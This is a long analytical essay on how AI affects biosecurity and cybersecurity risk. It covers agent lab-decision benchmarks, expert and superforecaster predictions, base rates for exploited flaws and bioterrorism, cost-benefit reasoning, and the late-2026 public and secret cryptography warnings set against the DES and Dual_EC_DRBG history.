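In a test from September, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that drug discovery and genomics laboratories had when they made 20 real decisions, and asked the agents to choose the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. The criteria were based on what each laboratory actually decided, so they may have penalised some reasonable alternatives.

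When given a one-sentence hint, the agents showed they had the knowledge they needed. An experienced scientist could often supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. This fits Moulange's view that trained people stand to gain more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with only basic university training in biology may also stand to gain more than novices.

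A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory (described in Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). A controlled trial with trained people would show more about what they can do with AI, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI and helped to run the 2025 trial, warns that such trials are much harder to organise. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure.

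Model developers are also trying to make their own tests more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because older tests used images chosen for scientific papers and could miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an evaluation of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, but the work was simulated.

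### From test scores to the risk of an epidemic

Two forecasting studies examined what results like these mean for the risk of a disaster. The first, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. They estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' estimates were similar.

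Most participants did not expect models to reach that level until after 2030, but o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Neither biological expertise nor general forecasting skill had prepared people for how fast AI improved on this test.

However, the risk did not necessarily jump to 1.5% that month, because the forecasters may have imagined the milestone arriving alongside other advances expected in the 2030s. When a model passes a test years early, AI may be progressing faster than people thought, or the test may be less closely tied to dangerous ability than they assumed.

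The experts' other answers support the second possibility. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Success at laboratory work should be much stronger evidence of danger than a high score on a written test, yet the experts' estimate for it was slightly lower. The difference may be noise, but the experts do not seem to have distinguished clearly between knowing how to do something and being able to do it. They also thought the risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies strengthened their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

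The second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts that researchers could soon check against the results of the laboratory trial. Before those results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of each group in the trial would complete the three core tasks. The table shows their median predictions. The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virology experts.

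| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest overall, and the virologists did worst. The virologists' biggest mistake was overestimating novices, 30% of whom they expected to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual share. But they were closer than the superforecasters on the relative effect of AI. They expected models to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected models to double it.

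These virologists underestimated how hard their own work was for novices, which is the opposite of the mistake that critics of the tacit-knowledge argument would expect. People who have performed a procedure for years may forget how many ways a beginner can fail. Virologists' training teaches them what the work requires, but the trial also depended on how untrained people would behave over eight weeks. A policymaker could reasonably trust virologists to identify the difficult steps without trusting their estimate of how many amateurs would get past them.

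One trial with 17 virologists is not enough to establish a general rule. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though the superforecasters' forecasts were still the lowest, and so the closest to the actual result, in more than 75% of resamples of the data. All three groups also overestimated how much models would help.

### What the trial changed

The forecasters disagreed much more about the risk of an outbreak than about the trial. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately had a median of 0.18%, and their estimates also varied widely. Most of the disagreement about risk must therefore have been about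 something other than novices' laboratory skill, such as how many people would attempt an attack or how often accidents happen.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 forecasters lowering their estimates, 30 keeping them the same and 9 raising them. The range of estimates also became much narrower. This may be partly because forecasters learned from the trial and partly because they moved towards the group, which would not make the group more accurate. The study cannot separate the two effects because participants saw both the results and the forecasts.

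The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they considered a future trial in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. A fivefold increase in laboratory success only about doubled the estimated risk. This is consistent with practitioners' argument that skill is one of several obstacles, but it also means that most forecasters thought skill mattered.

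After seeing the 2025 results, they expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure on the DNA task came from bad choices that newer models could help people avoid, so the 2026 figure may be too low. Repeating the trial would settle the question fairly cheaply. According to METR, the original cost $1.9 million, and finding skilled people to run it was harder than funding it, since four of them worked on it for more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial, so METR wants similar trials about every six months, with written tests in between.

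## How base rates, exposure and stakes produce opposite verdicts

Two careful people can accept the same laboratory result and still draw opposite conclusions about risk, so repeating the trial would not end the argument. They may compare the result with different past cases, or have seen different parts of the evidence. Even if they agree on the probability of an attack, one may have far more to lose.

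### Which past cases to count

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a class of similar cases, and it can change greatly with the choice of class. People who defend company networks usually start with all the flaws they might have to fix. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 48,000 flaws published in 2025 and found that attackers had used barely 1% of them by the end of the year. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws discovered with AI and found a similar rate, with 14 of them, or 1.3%, used by attackers. A defender who hears that a model has found another 1,000 flaws can reasonably expect attackers to use 10 to 15 of them.

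The share of flaws known to have been exploited rises over time. Fewer than half of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck added in 2025 to its list of exploited flaws dated from that year. This lag probably explains much of the gap between VulnCheck's 1% and the historical 5 to 6% that Just Security reported.

An intelligence officer is more likely to start with what attackers did. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 (*Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). Google's analysts could say who was responsible for 42 of them. State spies used 15 and customers of commercial spyware companies used 18, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), and criminals used the other nine. Because the count includes only flaws that attackers used, the officer can't use it to work out what share of all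 flaws attackers exploit, and asks instead how often a foreign unit finds a flaw when it wants one.

Suppose AI doubled the number of zero-days that state spies use in a year, from 15 to 30. An intelligence agency would be very worried, but the defender's 1% would rise by only about 0.03 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

But the officer's numbers are so small that they are easy to misread. Charrier and colleagues linked 12 zero-days to Chinese spying groups in 2023, 5 in 2024 and at least 10 in 2025. The count at least doubled between the last two years, but all three years together show no clear trend.

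The rate is different for other classes of flaws. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 were discovered because attackers were already using them. A hospital deciding which of 500 updates to install first should focus on the 1%, because most of those updates can safely wait. The 56.4% matters more if the hospital is deciding whether prompt updates are enough protection against ransomware, because no update exists yet for a zero-day.

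People can also disagree about whether to look at the number of exploited flaws or their ratio to published flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that Google counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the ratio of newly exploited flaws to published ones fell from 1.9% to 1.4%, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The ratio fell because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number of exploited ones.

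In biology, the base rate often comes from either past terrorist attacks or past state weapons programmes. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 other crimes with biological agents between 1990 and 2015. Many of the incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Together, the 66 killed six people, five of them in the American anthrax letter attacks of 2001. Biologists who start from this record will probably think the risk is small.

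The record of states is much worse. At least one state had an active biological weapons programme in most years of the last century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found 18 cases of use or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000, or about a 20% chance each year. They halved this to 10% because many of the cases were during wars between great powers. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

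Officials also watch current programmes. In an annual report in April 2025, the US State Department assessed that North Korea had a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The department also said in the report that China's military was using AI in biological research with potential military uses, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. But having a programme is very different from using a weapon, and a presentation by the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the US National Defense University, describes known use by states since 1945 as very limited.

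People argue most about the risk from a small group with nearly the skill of a state programme and none of a state's reasons for restraint, but neither record includes such a group. Terrorists have mostly lacked the skill, and states have had to worry about retaliation. Anyone who estimates that risk is therefore extrapolating.

### What each group gets to see

People who agree on the class may still have seen different cases from it. Garrity's count of 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 averages about 82 a month, compared with Google's 18. The counts differ partly because observers accept different evidence. A VulnCheck researcher told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the firm sometimes accepts a public post by a reputable researcher. He also said that other trackers largely omit WordPress plugins, which are website add-ons, unless they are extremely widely used.

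VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks using 61 of these flaws, but only 12 of them were on the US government's list, so someone who relied on that list would have missed four-fifths of the flaws used against the decoys. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws is also biased. It rose sharply from 2024, partly because more people were looking, as several security firms began systematically cataloguing flaws in WordPress plugins at about that time.

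Spying is harder to detect than crime because spies try to stay hidden for years, whereas ransomware gangs announce themselves to their victims. State spies prefer to attack routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network, most of which cannot run the software that detects intruders. Charrier and colleagues therefore think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices is probably too low.

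Suppose that in one year criminals and spies each carry out 100 intrusions. A security company detects 60 of the criminals' intrusions and 10 of the spies', so it concludes that spies are behind 14% of intrusions. An intelligence agency detects 10 of the criminals' and 60 of the spies', so it concludes that spies are behind 86%. Both have correctly counted the intrusions they detected, but the true figure is 50%.

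State spies used at least 15 of the 90 zero-days in Google's count, and may have used some or all of the 48 that Google could not attribute. Their share was therefore between 17% and 70%.

Practitioners mostly see their own networks. A security chief at a large bank sees many attacks fail because the bank has good defences, and may underestimate what the same attacks do to a school. Intelligence analysts follow a hacking unit because it is already dangerous, and may come to think most attackers are as patient and well funded as the ones they study.

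Biologists see many failed experiments, nearly all by people doing legitimate work. They learn how difficult the work is but very little about how many people would attempt an attack. They can also overestimate the difficulty, because a student may give up on a method after a few months, whereas a state programme could keep trying for years. But the virologists who forecast the results of the laboratory trial underestimated the difficulty and expected far too many novices to succeed.

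Officials see suspected weapons programmes, and suspicions can be wrong. In *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, Carus (2015) found that some supposed uses of biological weapons never happened or have little evidence behind them. He also found many remaining gaps, so the true number of attacks could be higher or lower than recorded. One unresolved case can make a big difference. Millett and Snyder-Beattie include an epidemic with more than 17,000 human cases that some people allege was deliberate, though nobody has confirmed it.

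The usual correction is to estimate how likely a case was to be detected and adjust the count accordingly. If the security company in the example knew that it detected only 10% of spying, it could multiply its 10 cases by 10 to get the correct total of 100. But if it wrongly believed that it detected 5%, it would estimate 200. The correction depends most on the detection rate for the quietest attacks, which is the rate people know least about.

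### How much each side has to lose

Two people who agree on the probability of an attack can still make opposite decisions. A simple rule says that a precaution is worth taking when

probability × loss avoided > cost

Suppose a firm and a state agree that the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year, and each is considering a measure that would prevent it completely. All the figures are invented.

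| | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in a year | 1% | 1% |
| Loss avoided | $50 million | $100 billion |
| Expected loss avoided per year | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| Cost of the measure per year | $2 million | $200 million |
| Decision | Decline | Accept |
| Probability at which the measure breaks even | 4% | 0.2% |

The firm would pay four times what it could expect to save, while the state would save five times what it paid. The last row shows that the firm should decline and the state should accept at any probability between 0.2% and 4%, so arguing about the probability within that range is a waste of time.

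The firm's calculation leaves out losses that fall on other people. If the attack would also cost the firm's customers $300 million, the total expected loss would be $3.5 million a year, and the $2 million measure would be worthwhile for the firm and its customers combined. But the firm would still lose money by paying for it alone. The state would then have a good reason to require the measure or pay for it, even though the firm had judged its own interests correctly.

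Officials also have reason to give more weight to the largest disasters. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite research on chemical and biological terrorism which found that attacks become only about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. At that rate, attacks that kill 1,000 people are about 30 times rarer than attacks that kill one, so they account for about 33 times as many expected deaths. Someone who looks at the typical attack will see almost no harm, because most of the expected harm comes from attacks that have hardly ever happened.

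The same rule applies to real spending. The United States spent $1.61 billion on biosecurity programmes in the 2019 fiscal year, when nobody reported an attack, according to the review *The electrochemical detection of bioterrorism agents*. The programmes could still have been worth the money. If an attack would cost $100 billion, they would break even by cutting the yearly chance of one by 1.6 percentage points. We can't tell from one year without attacks whether they cut the risk by anything like that much.

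### When technology changes the odds

A base rate reflects the conditions that produced it. Attackers used about 1% of new flaws when writing an exploit took scarce expert labour and people did most of the searching for flaws. AI changes both conditions. Making exploits easier to write could push the rate up, but the discovery of thousands of minor flaws pushes it down.

The number of published flaws has also grown for reasons that have little to do with attackers. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, mentions organisations clearing their backlogs and researchers examining open-source projects they used to ignore. Suppose attackers use 500 of 25,000 published flaws in one half-year and 600 of 50,000 in the next. The exploited share falls from 2% to 1.2%, but defenders face 100 more exploited flaws.

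Established methods of estimating cyber risk have a similar weakness. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that these methods were designed for human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable, and that the methods cannot model rapid changes in ability.

Base rates are even less informative about events that have never happened. No bioterrorist attack killed hundreds of people between 1972 and 2014. If the chance was the same every year, it could have been as high as about 7%, since even then there would be roughly a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no such attack in 42 years. The record rules out very high probabilities but can't distinguish 5% from 0.01%.

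People adjust for new technology by judgment, and the adjustments can be huge. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past wars and terrorist attacks to estimate the chance that biological weapons would cause human extinction. Their yearly figures add up to less than 0.02% by 2100. But in an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate for extinction from an engineered pandemic was 2%, more than 100 times higher. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recognise that the survey answers may have been little more than guesses, and that their own extrapolation leaves out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build.

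Base rates still matter here, because if people reason only from what could go wrong, almost any precaution will pass the expected-loss rule once someone imagines a large enough disaster. Against a loss of $10 trillion, a $200 million measure would break even by lowering the probability by 0.002 percentage points, and nobody can tell a 0.002% chance from a 0.0002% one. The same reasoning could support restricting a model because it might help to cause a pandemic, or releasing it because it might help to find the vaccine.

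A better forecast starts with the base rate and adjusts it for a specific change. Someone who expects AI to increase attacks should be able to say which step it makes easier, how much that step was limiting attackers, and what the data would look like if they were right. For example, attackers used roughly 420 of the flaws published in 2025. If a shortage of exploit writers had been the only limit, and AI meant an exploit took a tenth of the work to write, that number might rise towards 4,200 a year. If attackers already had all the exploits they wanted, the number would hardly change.

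So far the increase has been much smaller than tenfold, though probably too large to ignore. VulnCheck counted a 10% increase for the first half of 2026, and Google counted about 70% to August. Google's analysts thought most of their increase came from attackers quickly turning published flaws into exploits, possibly with AI tools that study updates to see what they fix. Mascellino describes a flaw in remote-access software that an AI system discovered. One group of attackers was using it within four days of publication, and five more joined within the week. Zero-day use rose less, from 8 a month to 11, although it jumped to 22 in August. A forecaster could therefore raise the estimate a good deal for recently published flaws and less for zero-days, at least until it is clear whether August was a fluke.

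The same method gives a fairly modest answer for bioterrorism. There was about one recorded incident a year, and 1 in 42 killed anyone. If AI tripled that share, there would be a fatal attack about every 14 years instead of every 42. Predicting a catastrophe would require separate evidence that AI will also lead many more people to attempt attacks, or that it will make each attack far deadlier, though both are possible.

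### Finding out why two people disagree

It is easiest to test whether the stakes explain a dispute, by giving both people the same probability and asking what each would do. If they still choose differently, more evidence about the probability won't resolve their disagreement, and they should discuss who bears the loss and who pays for the precaution. It helps if they first write down their own estimates, before anyone mentions a policy, so that they can't adjust them to suit the decision they want.

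If a practitioner and an official would make the same choice at the same probability, an analyst can ask each of them which past cases they counted and what total they divided by. Each can then work out the base rate for the other's reference class. If they get the same rate for each class, they agree about the data and disagree about which class fits the new situation. If their rates differ, they have probably seen different cases, and combining their records should bring them closer.

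Garrity judged the danger "overhyped", while Google concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Neither was deciding whether to pay for a precaution, so the stakes can't explain the difference. The choice of measure explains part of it, because Garrity stressed the falling share of flaws that attackers used and Google stressed the rising number. But their numbers also grew at very different rates, which suggests that they were seeing different attacks. Garrity's data also stopped in June, while Google's included the jump in August. Combining the two lists month by month would show how much real disagreement was left.

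The argument over the April meeting with American bank chiefs looks more like a dispute about stakes. Isaac Evans of Semgrep may well have been right that the official response went beyond what anyone knew about Mythos, and Bessent and Powell may still have been right to call the meeting. It took only a few hours of the bankers' time, so even a very small chance of preventing a banking crisis would have justified it, though the same evidence would not have justified ordering banks to shut down online banking for a week.

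Practitioners and officials can't combine their records when one side's cases are secret. An outsider who hears only an agency's conclusion can't tell whether the agency has seen attacks that nobody else has seen or has counted the same attacks differently.

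## What secret information adds: the cryptography warnings of late 2026

Officials sometimes tell sceptical practitioners that seeing the secret evidence would change their minds. Outsiders can rarely test that claim, but they had a partial chance in the first week of December 2026. AI models had recently produced two unrelated sets of codebreaking results. Anthropic published one set, while the US government and the companies that knew about the other kept its details secret.

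Both sets concerned public-key cryptography, which lets computers agree on a secret key over an open line and check that a website or software update is genuine. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, invented in the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which is newer and more efficient, relies on the difficulty of working out how many times a point on a curve has been added to itself. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so in 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, released post-quantum replacements. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

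### The results that anyone could check

Rumours of an AI breakthrough, including false claims that RSA was broken, had been building for two weeks, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Just before the news came out, cryptographers set up a panel to assess such discoveries. It had 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry, according to Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026). Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the panel but said it was independent of the company.

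Anthropic had given several members its results on 16 November, and it published the results in four papers on 30 November. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. The papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, so a sceptical mathematician could run the check independently.

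The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its verdict the same day in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured block of a lattice. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep every block the same size and gain strength by adding more blocks, so the attack gains little against them. Even against their weakest versions, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are impractical.

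The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether it would ever become more efficient than the older attacks. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, at the highest security level they could support. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them.

### The discoveries that nobody published

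On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of National Security Systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries that affected some cryptography in use. The NSA did not describe the discoveries but wrote that, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, they presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

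The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). Kobie's *Confused by warnings?* (2026) concluded that American agencies could not agree whether AI threatened encryption.

But the NSA signed both statements, and both can be true. In its own announcement, the NSA warned people who protect state secrets, and it considered the danger from quantum computers as well as the discoveries. The joint statement was meant for everyone and covered only the discoveries. An attack that cost $50 million per key would not be a widespread threat, but a foreign intelligence service might gladly pay that to read a rival's war plans.

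Many people heard only the alarming half. Elon Musk wrote that "older protocols are no longer secure", and the price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell. Segal objected in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the agencies had not made Musk's claim. Some of the alarm came from practitioners. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people after a briefing, "Do not ignore this", and advised them to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Shostack (2026) recounts in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, the former NSA official who had contributed to the alarmed SANS briefing in April, now urged calm and called the move a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

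NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this confidence appears to cover only the published lattice work. NIST named no algorithms and did not mention the private disclosures, so its statement could not reassure anyone about the cryptography they were already using.

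That day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of the discovery from the NSA through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security".

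On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies agreed that there was no immediate threat to the public, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

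### What outsiders worked out

Before that statement, cryptographers had searched for clues in the technical guidance that the NSA published with its warning. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. It still allowed those two curves and RSA with long keys as stopgaps. Valsorda inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit curves, which websites and messaging apps use heavily, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, reached a similar view in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He thought the continued approval of RSA suggested that AI had made no progress on factoring.

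The inference is plausible but uncertain. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, warns that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each type, so a missing algorithm is not necessarily weak. Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, the most common 256-bit curve approved by NIST, was broken. This may not be independent confirmation, because Bellovin had relied on Valsorda's analysis and Schneier's source may have read it too. If so, their agreement adds little evidence to Valsorda's analysis.

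Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and cryptographers may call the curve broken if somebody finds an attack that takes noticeably fewer. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years for 2¹²⁸ steps, 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰, and two weeks for 2⁸⁰. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a major result but would not put anyone's messages at risk yet. If it took 2⁸⁰, a rich government could read selected traffic. Outsiders may have identified the right curve, but they had no way to find out how many steps the attack took.

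### Who judged which evidence

| Who | Evidence judged | Verdict | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography Incident Review Group | Published lattice papers | Far short of breaking the new standards | Continue the move |
| NSA | Undisclosed discoveries, plus quantum computers | Significant threat to sensitive information | Accelerate immediately |
| NSA, CISA and the cyber director's office | Undisclosed discoveries | No immediate and widespread threat | Move faster |
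| NIST | Published papers; perhaps nothing else | Confident in the new standards | Accelerate aggressively |
| Britain's cyber security centre | Undisclosed discoveries, through the NSA | New and valid, but no immediate threat | Treat existing deadlines as binding |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own undisclosed discoveries | No immediate threat to the public | Move faster |

The panel had judged attacks on the new standards, while the NSA was warning about some of the old systems. A reader who saw only the headlines could have thought that independent cryptographers were calm and the NSA was alarmed about the same research. No independent expert has published an assessment of the secret discoveries. Soghoian understands that the outsiders who know the details had to promise secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

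Officials did know something that most practitioners did not. The companies that made the discoveries have confirmed them, and Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which makes a simple mistake less likely. But the knowledge came from researchers at AI companies, who reported the weaknesses to the government, rather than from spying or a special understanding of adversaries. The people who didn't know were mostly other practitioners, and an engineer at one of those companies may have known more than most officials at NIST.

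Even with the confirmation, the public knows only that there are weaknesses, not how much easier they make an attack, which determines the risk. Whitehouse's statement adds little to the NSA's on this point, because he learned of the discovery from the NSA.

### Why the advice was so similar

Everyone recommended post-quantum cryptography partly because the case for it was already strong without the secret. In June 2026 a White House order had told federal agencies to protect key agreement in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and signatures by the end of 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). An adversary can also record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once an attack becomes practical. A rule usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca gives the condition for being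 too late:

time to migrate + time the data must stay secret > time until an attack works

Suppose that migration takes four years and that the discoveries have brought a practical attack forward from 15 years away to 5. The NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years, as Bellovin notes, so it is too late for those secrets if an attack arrives within 79 years. That was already true before the discoveries. A company whose data stays sensitive for two years is too late only if an attack arrives within six, so it would have been safe before the discoveries but isn't now. Secret information about timing can therefore matter most to ordinary organisations, which are the least likely to receive it.

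It matters even more for signatures. Nobody gains by recording a signature and forging it decades later, so organisations could put off replacing signatures until a quantum computer was close. If an ordinary computer can break some elliptic curves, they may have less time. Valsorda thinks replacing signatures used to be a job for later and is now a current one.

How organisations act on the secret information is better evidence of its importance than how they describe it. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which also knows about the discovery, kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030, though it still put "urgent action" in the headline of its advice. The companies can replace their software quickly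 and have secrets that foreign spies would want to steal, while the British timetable has to work for hospitals and power stations. The companies' haste suggests that the discoveries are serious, but it doesn't show how soon everyone else must act.

Vague warnings also cause problems. Soghoian fears an upgrade like the one before the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing, and notes that hurried changes can take important systems down. An organisation that doesn't know which algorithm is weak may replace everything at once, or spend its limited money on RSA when its elliptic curves need replacing first.

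### DES and the secret that protected people

The NSA has asked for this kind of trust before. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, a cipher designed by IBM with the NSA's involvement. DES scrambles a message partly by using eight small tables, called S-boxes, to replace some bits with others. The tables changed while the NSA was reviewing the design, and neither IBM nor the agency would explain why. Many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness.

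Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers by tracking how a small difference between two messages passes through the cipher's rounds. DES resisted it surprisingly well, and altering DES's tables usually made the cipher weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, revealed that the team had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its reasons secret to avoid revealing a method that worked against many other ciphers. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped strengthen the tables, although IBM's designers have disputed how much of the work was the agency's.

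The same history says the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two academic cryptographers, estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The NSA had helped protect DES against an attack that few people knew about, while pressing for a key short enough for a well-funded organisation to find by trying every possibility.

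### Dual_EC_DRBG and the secret that exposed people

Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating random numbers, which cryptography needs to make keys. The NSA promoted it, and NIST made it a standard in 2006. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, without a convincing explanation of where they came from. In simplified form, the generator held a secret number r, output rQ as its random number and used rP to produce its next secret.

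In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed why the choice of points mattered. Suppose that whoever chose them knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take an output and multiply it by d:

d × rQ = r × dQ = rP

The result reveals the generator's next secret, which lets an attacker compute every later output. The real generator omitted 16 bits from each output, but an attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities. Shumow and Ferguson could show that such a trapdoor was possible, but not that anyone had kept d.

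In 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. The NSA has not admitted to planting a trapdoor, but in 2015 its research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote that it should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers found that a trapdoor was possible. An attacker had also broken into the code of the firewall maker Juniper and replaced Q with a different point, which would have let them use the same weakness.

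The affair also cast suspicion on P-256, because an NSA employee had supplied an unexplained starting value, or seed, for that curve. int08h's *P-256, Workhorse Elliptic Curve, Dies at 29* (2026), a mock obituary, alludes to a discovery in October 2026 that the seed came from an ordinary random-number function and a clock reading. If so, people had spent years worrying about a seed that was probably not chosen to weaken the curve, while the underlying mathematics may have had an unrelated weakness.

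In both cases, outsiders were right about what they could inspect. Diffie and Hellman could count the bits in a DES key, and Shumow and Ferguson could do the algebra. Outsiders were wrong about the DES tables, where they had to guess the reason for an unexplained decision. Until the evidence came out, they could hardly tell a secret improvement from secret sabotage.

### What the present secret could hide

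The public statements of December 2026 are all consistent with an attack that a few governments could afford to use on selected targets. If such an attack existed, both "no immediate and widespread threat" and Whitehouse's remark about national security would be accurate. The statements are also consistent with a much weaker result that reduced the safety margin of certain curves without letting anyone read a message. In that case, the strongest reason to hurry would be the fear that AI will soon find a stronger attack.

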